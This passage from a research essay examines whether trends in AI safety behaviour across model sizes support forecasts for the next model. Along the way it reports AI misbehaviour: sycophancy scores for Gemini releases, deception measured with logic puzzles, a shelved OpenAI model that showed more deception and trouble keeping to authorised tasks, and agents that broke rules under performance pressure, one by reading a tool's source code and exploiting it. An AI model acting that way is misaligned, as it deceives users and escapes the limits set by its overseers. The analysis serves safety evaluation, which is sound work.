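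The result may not carry over to a model with a much longer training run. The extra text equalled about 1% of the model's earlier training data, and the effect nearly disappeared when that share fell to a few hundredths of a percent. For a model trained on 6 trillion tokens, 1% would be 60 billion tokens. The experiment also didn't directly test the effect of size, since every model had about 1B parameters.

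Comparing model sizes partway through training can mislead, so a developer has to test its finished models to learn how they scale. Suppose its 1B and 10B models both refuse 90% of harmful requests after fine-tuning, but their final pretraining data differed. If they lost refusals in the next stage of training at the two rates that Lu and colleagues observed, one would finish at about 58% and the other at 66%. The difference between the two sizes would grow from zero to about 8 points.

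### When the order of two sizes reverses

Successive releases often include more than one size, which makes it possible to see whether the effect of size itself changes. Keough (2026), in *The Granularity Gap*, tested eight versions of Google's Gemini across three generations. The 350 prompts invited models to flatter the user, accept false claims or endorse bad behaviour, and an AI judge scored the replies for sycophancy from 1 (none) to 5. Google hasn't published the sizes of these models, but Pro is the larger and more capable line and Flash the smaller:

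| | Flash | Pro | Pro minus Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | 1.71 | 1.94 | +0.23 |
| Gemini 3.0 | 1.53 | 1.46 | −0.07 |
| Change between releases | −0.18 | −0.48 | |

Moving from 2.5 Flash to 3.0 Pro lowers the score by 0.25. We can divide this change into a size effect and a recipe effect in two ways. If we go through 2.5 Pro, the larger size raises the score by 0.23 and the new recipe lowers it by 0.48. If we go through 3.0 Flash, the new recipe lowers the score by 0.18 and the larger size lowers it by another 0.07. Both divisions are correct, because the effect of size depended on the recipe. Someone with data on only 2.5 Flash and 3.0 Pro could not have seen this, and might have credited the whole improvement to size.

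The reversal in Gemini 3.0 is slight, and the evidence for it is weak. The Pro figure seems to average two versions, Pro Preview and Pro Low. Pro Preview scored 1.42, which implies about 1.50 for Pro Low, so the two differ by as much as Pro and Flash do. Pro Preview also judged the responses, and it had the lowest score of any version tested. Keough checked its judgments against those of five human raters, but the raters were Keough and four acquaintances, three of them family members. The averages also include conditions where the prompt told the model to challenge false claims, and those instructions greatly reduced sycophancy.

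The deterioration in Gemini 2.5 is better established. Without any such instructions, the average score rose by 0.74 from the 2.0 generation to the 2.5 generation, and it rose in all 1,000 resamples of the responses. Still, this increase does little to predict the next release's score. The Flash models scored 1.43, 1.71 and 1.53 in successive generations, whereas a line through the first two scores would have predicted 1.99 for the third.

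*Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2025) found that greater capability didn't consistently reduce deception either. It gave 16 models logic puzzles about whether one person could reach another through a chain of contacts, and nothing in the prompts rewarded a false answer. One score measured how often a model got a long chain wrong but answered a simpler question about the same chain correctly. The other measured whether its errors leaned consistently in one direction. The paper treats high values on both scores as evidence of deception.

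"Deception" may be too strong a word for this behaviour. A model that treats long chains as complete and checks only short ones could score high on both measures without intending to mislead. A new release might then appear more honest because its developer improved its reasoning, or less honest because it learned a different shortcut. This is another reason not to attribute differences in these scores between releases to the effect of size on honesty.

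### The releases that never happened

A developer's public history also leaves out the models it decided not to release. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it. Reuters reported in September 2026, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, that safety chief Saachi Jain said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and difficulty keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

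A plot of OpenAI's releases would omit the model it held back between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Suppose, with invented figures, that the three models deceived users in 10%, 25% and 11% of tests. The public would see a rise of one percentage point, while the developer would see a rise of 15 points and then a fall of 14. Holding back such models is good for users, but it makes the release history look smoother than the training process was.

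The shelved model is useful evidence of how much results can vary from one model to the next, but much weaker evidence about scale, because the public reports don't separate any change in size from changes in training.

### Why a history is not a growth curve

Releases also depend on one another, because developers respond to what went wrong last time. A simple model shows what this can do to a trend. Let y_t be the failure rate of release t. Suppose each release is ten times larger than the last, which by itself adds β points, and the developer removes a fraction k of the previous release's excess over a target y*:

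y_{t+1} = y_t + β − k(y_t − y*).

With β = 10, a target of 5% and a first release that meets it, a developer who corrects half of each release's excess in the next one (k = 0.5) gets failure rates of 5%, 15%, 20%, 22.5% and 23.75%. Every increase in size still adds 10 points, and the curve levels off only because the developer's corrections grow. Someone who saw only the failure rates could think the behaviour was approaching a natural limit.

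If the developer overcorrects, with k = 1.5, the rates are 5%, 15%, 10% and 12.5%. They change direction, much as the Flash scores rose and then fell, even though the effect of size never changes. So a reversal between releases doesn't show that the effect of size has reversed. To show that, the developer needs at least two sizes within each release, as in the Gemini comparison, and must have trained them the same way.

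## When does a trend support a forecast for the next model?

A developer that has tested several sizes of one model family, all trained the same way, can estimate a slope for its own training recipe. That slope describes existing models. Using it to forecast a larger model's behaviour also assumes that the trend keeps its shape, that it continues past the largest size tested, and that the recipe stays the same. Each assumption adds error, most of which is not included in the slope's usual margin of error.

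### Distance, shape and recipe

The error from distance is the easiest to calculate. For a straight line, the standard error of a forecast for one new model is

s √(1 + 1/m + (x* − x̄)²/S),

where s is the typical distance of a model from the line, m is the number of sizes tested and x* is the new model's log size. The average log size tested is x̄, and S is the sum of squared distances from that average. With five sizes spread evenly over two units of log size, the error is 1.1s in the middle of the range and 1.3s at the largest size. It rises to 1.7s one unit further out and 2.2s two units out. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) describes the same widening for forecasts of training loss, and adds that estimating a floor, the level at which the curve flattens out, makes the forecast less certain still.

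The formula takes for granted that the line stays straight. Here is an invented failure rate that levels off at 20%, together with a line fitted to the logits of its first three values:

| | 1B | 10B | 100B | 1,000B | 10,000B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curve with a floor | 40% | 30% | 25% | 22.5% | 21% |
| Straight line in logits | 39% | 31% | 24% | 19% | 14% |

With ordinary measurement error, nobody could tell the two apart up to 100B, but two steps later they differ by 7 points. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, found this problem in real loss curves. They fitted the same kind of curve to separate samples of 128 training runs at 4M, 8M, 17M and 34M parameters. The curves agreed near the data, but their estimated floors varied widely. In a comparison of two network designs, one eventually overtook the other if each was assumed to have its own floor, but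 not if both were assumed to share one.

A trend can also steepen. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) considers a total made up of several kinds of failure, each growing as its own power of model size. The fastest-growing kind gradually dominates, so a line fitted to small models on logarithmic axes predicts too few failures for large ones. Suppose one kind stays at 90 failures per 10,000 prompts, while another starts at 3 for a 1B model and triples with each tenfold increase in size. The totals are 93 at 1B, 99 at 10B and 117 at 100B. A line fitted to these totals predicts 129 at 1,000B, but the true total is 171.

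Canale's proof doesn't apply to failures that level off, and the forecast can then err in the opposite direction. In the Gemma 3 results from Deniz and colleagues, a line fitted to the logits at 1B, 4B and 12B predicts unsafe answers to 19% of harmful requests at 27B. The actual figure was 14.5%. This was within the forecast's 95% prediction interval, but that interval ran from 0.6% to 91% because three points give almost no information about scatter.

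No formula for the forecast error of a fitted line accounts for a change in the training recipe, which can put the next model on a different curve. The effect of size can even reverse, as may have happened between two generations of Gemini in Keough's audit. A developer has to estimate this error from its own history, or forecast only for models trained with the same recipe.

### When a borrowed curve works

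The best evidence that trends can transfer between families comes from training loss. Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2025), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, collected results from 485 models in more than 40 families and fitted over 1,000 curves of the form

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

L is the loss, N the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and E its floor. All five fitted quantities differed between families, often greatly.

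They then took A and α, which describe the effect of size, from earlier published work and estimated the other parameters from a single training run in the new family. Checkpoints from one run differ in D but not in N, so they show how loss falls with more data but not how it changes with size. The forecast's entire size effect therefore came from other models. For OLMo, this method predicted the 7B model's loss from checkpoints of a 1B model with an error below 1%.

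This works even though A and α vary so much. A likely reason is that they vary together, along a nearly straight line, so quite different pairs can produce similar curves over the model sizes that developers train.

Forecasts that used borrowed values were less accurate when the target model was much larger than the model they started from. In the OPT family, the error for the 175B model was 15% when the forecast started from the 30B model, 25% from 13B and 37% from 8.7B. By comparison, assuming that the largest model would be no better than the best smaller one gave an average error of 18% across families. The borrowed values also failed for T5-Pile, which has a different architecture from most of the others.

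There is little reason to expect forecasts of refusal or sycophancy to work as well as forecasts of loss. Every developer trains its models to reduce loss, and larger models nearly always reach a lower one, so a size effect estimated from other families at least has the right sign. Safety behaviour depends on post-training, where developers pursue different goals with different data. Developers can also measure loss many times during a pretraining run, but they can measure refusal in a finished assistant only after post-training.

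The direction of a trend can also differ between families and between behaviours. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tests whether agents break rules when under pressure to meet a performance target. In GPT-OSS, the 120B model behaved unsafely in 12.5% of cases where the 20B model had been safe, sometimes because it read a tool's source code and exploited what it found. In Qwen3.6, the larger model was safe in 16.2% of cases where the 27B model failed, and did worse in only 1.2%. The larger Qwen3.6 model is proprietary, so its training recipe may differ, but a GPT-OSS forecast based on the Qwen3.6 trend would have wrongly predicted that the larger model would be safer. So would a forecast based on GPT-OSS's responses to harmful requests, where Deniz and colleagues found the 120B model safer.

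A good forecast of loss is not enough to predict even a model's capabilities. Lourie and colleagues point out that models with equal loss have equal capabilities only if their pretraining data is the same. They also cite an earlier finding that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably.

### Two forecasts that failed

*Feedback That Backfires*, the study of agents that repeat failed tool calls, shows how uncertain a predicted threshold can be. The tendency weakened by 9.5 nats per tenfold increase in model size, and the line fitted to all six models reached zero at 37.6B parameters, about 22 times the size of the largest model tested. Leaving out one model at a time moved that point to anywhere from 20B to 79B.

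In the published values, dropping the largest model gives the low end of this range, with a slope of about 10.9, and dropping the smallest gives the high end, with a slope of about 7.9. So a fairly modest change in slope, caused by which of these two models is left out, moved the threshold by a factor of almost four. The paper rightly gives the 37.6B figure in order to argue against it.

A plan written in advance doesn't make the forecast right, but it does show when the forecast is wrong. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior*, studied emotional-support conversations. One of their measures was advice restraint, which means holding back advice when the user only wants to be heard. Before scoring the data, they predicted that it would improve sharply at a middle step in each family's range. They measured the improvement with Cliff's delta, the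 chance that a random score from the larger model beats one from the smaller, minus the reverse. Even their more lenient threshold was 0.50:

| Family | Predicted step | Cliff's delta |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | mini to standard | 0.05 |
| Qwen3.5 | 9B to 27B | 0.21 |
| Claude 4.5 | Haiku to Sonnet | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 | Flash-Lite to Flash | 0.11 |

The prediction failed in all four. Another prediction failed because the smallest models already scored near the maximum on safety, which left no room for the expected rise. A measure of how well the model matched the user's emotional tone jumped instead of improving smoothly as predicted. In total, the data contradicted six of the ten predictions and supported two.

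After seeing the results, Huang and colleagues noticed that the jump they had expected in advice restraint appeared in emotional tone instead, at different steps in different families. That may be a real pattern, but it needs a new test. They kept their register of predictions internally, so outsiders have to trust the dates, though the register is less suspicious because it includes six failed predictions.

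### A procedure

These cases suggest the following steps for a developer or an outside analyst:

1. Name the estimand. A forecast for the same recipe at a larger size is different from a forecast for the next release, whatever its recipe turns out to be.
2. Choose the families, sizes, test and scale before seeing any results, and decide what will count as no answer. Canale did this for the compute needed to correct sycophancy in Qwen2.5. The estimate was that compute grows as size to the power 0.89, but the margin of error was too wide to show that it grows more slowly than size, so under the registered rule the question stayed open.
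3. Measure at least four or five sizes in each family, as far apart as possible. By Canale's formula, the 95% margin on a slope over two units of log size is about 9.0s with three evenly spaced sizes, 2.9s with four and 2.0s with five. Choshen and colleagues also call five models a safe bet.
4. Plot each family separately and look at the slopes between neighbouring sizes. In Canale's Qwen2.5 data, the compute needed to correct answers such as power-seeking ones grew as size to the power 0.48 overall, but the exponent approached 1 among the largest models. The overall figure would be a poor guide to the next size.
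5. Fit a slope for each family, and keep the awkward sizes. Choshen and colleagues tried to spot bad models by checking how well the others predicted each one. In 58% of cases, dropping the worst-predicted model gave the least accurate forecast of all.
6. Report a prediction interval for the new model, not just a margin of error for the slope.
7. Hold out whole families to test a borrowed slope, and the largest sizes to test the shape of the curve.
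8. Record the forecast publicly before the model is released.

When a forecast is tested by holding out model sizes, it matters how far the held-out size is from the sizes used to fit the trend. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* gives 95% intervals for capability benchmark scores, and nearly all of them contained the actual scores. But for each target it held out only related models of the same size, which tests forecasts for a new size, not a new family. Canale reanalysed the attacks on Pythia classifiers by Howe and colleagues and asked how much compute it took to push the attack success rate below 10%. A curve fitted without the largest model gave a 95% interval that contained the compute needed for that model. This is encouraging, but the held-out model was only about twice the size of the next largest. A forecast for a model ten times larger needs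 a test over a similar gap in size.

### From 30B to 300B

Suppose a developer has measured flip rates in five sizes of one family and plans a 300B model:

| 0.3B | 1B | 3B | 10B | 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34% | 28% | 29% | 23% | 22% |

On the logit scale, the rate falls by 0.29 for each tenfold increase in size, and the models scatter around the fitted line with a standard deviation of 0.092. The line gives a rate of 17% at 300B. Data from other families would hardly change the slope. If slopes vary between families with a standard deviation of 0.21, as in the earlier meta-analysis of five invented families, partial pooling gives the developer's own slope 93% of the weight.

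The interval around 17% depends on which errors the developer includes. Each row here adds one more:

| Error added | Margin in logits | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Scatter of the new model around a known line | 0.29 | 13% to 22% |
| Uncertainty about the line itself | 0.49 | 11% to 25% |
| A change of shape beyond 30B | 0.69 | 9% to 29% |
| New post-training | 1.24 | 6% to 42% |

The first margin is 0.092 times 3.18, the multiplier for a line fitted to five points. The second uses the forecast formula, which multiplies the scatter by 1.67 at this distance.

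To check the shape of the trend, the developer uses six other families that it chose in advance. In each, it fits a line to the smaller sizes and forecasts a model ten times larger. Suppose these forecasts typically miss by 0.20 logits more than scatter and uncertainty about the line can explain. With six families, the multiplier is 2.45, which gives a margin of 0.49 logits. Independent margins combine roughly as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the total margin is 0.69 logits.

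To estimate the error from changes in the training recipe, the developer looks at its last five changes to post-training. Suppose these typically moved the flip rate by 0.40 logits at a fixed model size, in no consistent direction. That adds a margin of 1.03 logits, more than all the other errors combined.

The chance that the 300B model flips less often than the 30B model is about 93% with only the first two errors and about 74% with all four. The trend therefore supports a forecast for the same recipe fairly well, but gives much less support to a forecast for the next release. A developer that had tested only its 30B model would have weaker support for either forecast. Borrowing the slope from the five-family meta-analysis would give an interval of 9% to 32%, even before allowing for a change of shape or recipe.

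More questions or more small models would do little to narrow the interval in the last row. Applying the new post-training to the existing base models, from 0.3B to 30B, and refitting the line would help more, because the developer would then have measured most of the recipe error. Until then, the developer should publish the last two intervals separately and say which recipe each one assumes. A flip rate of 35% in the 300B model would contradict the forecast for the old recipe but not the one for a new recipe.
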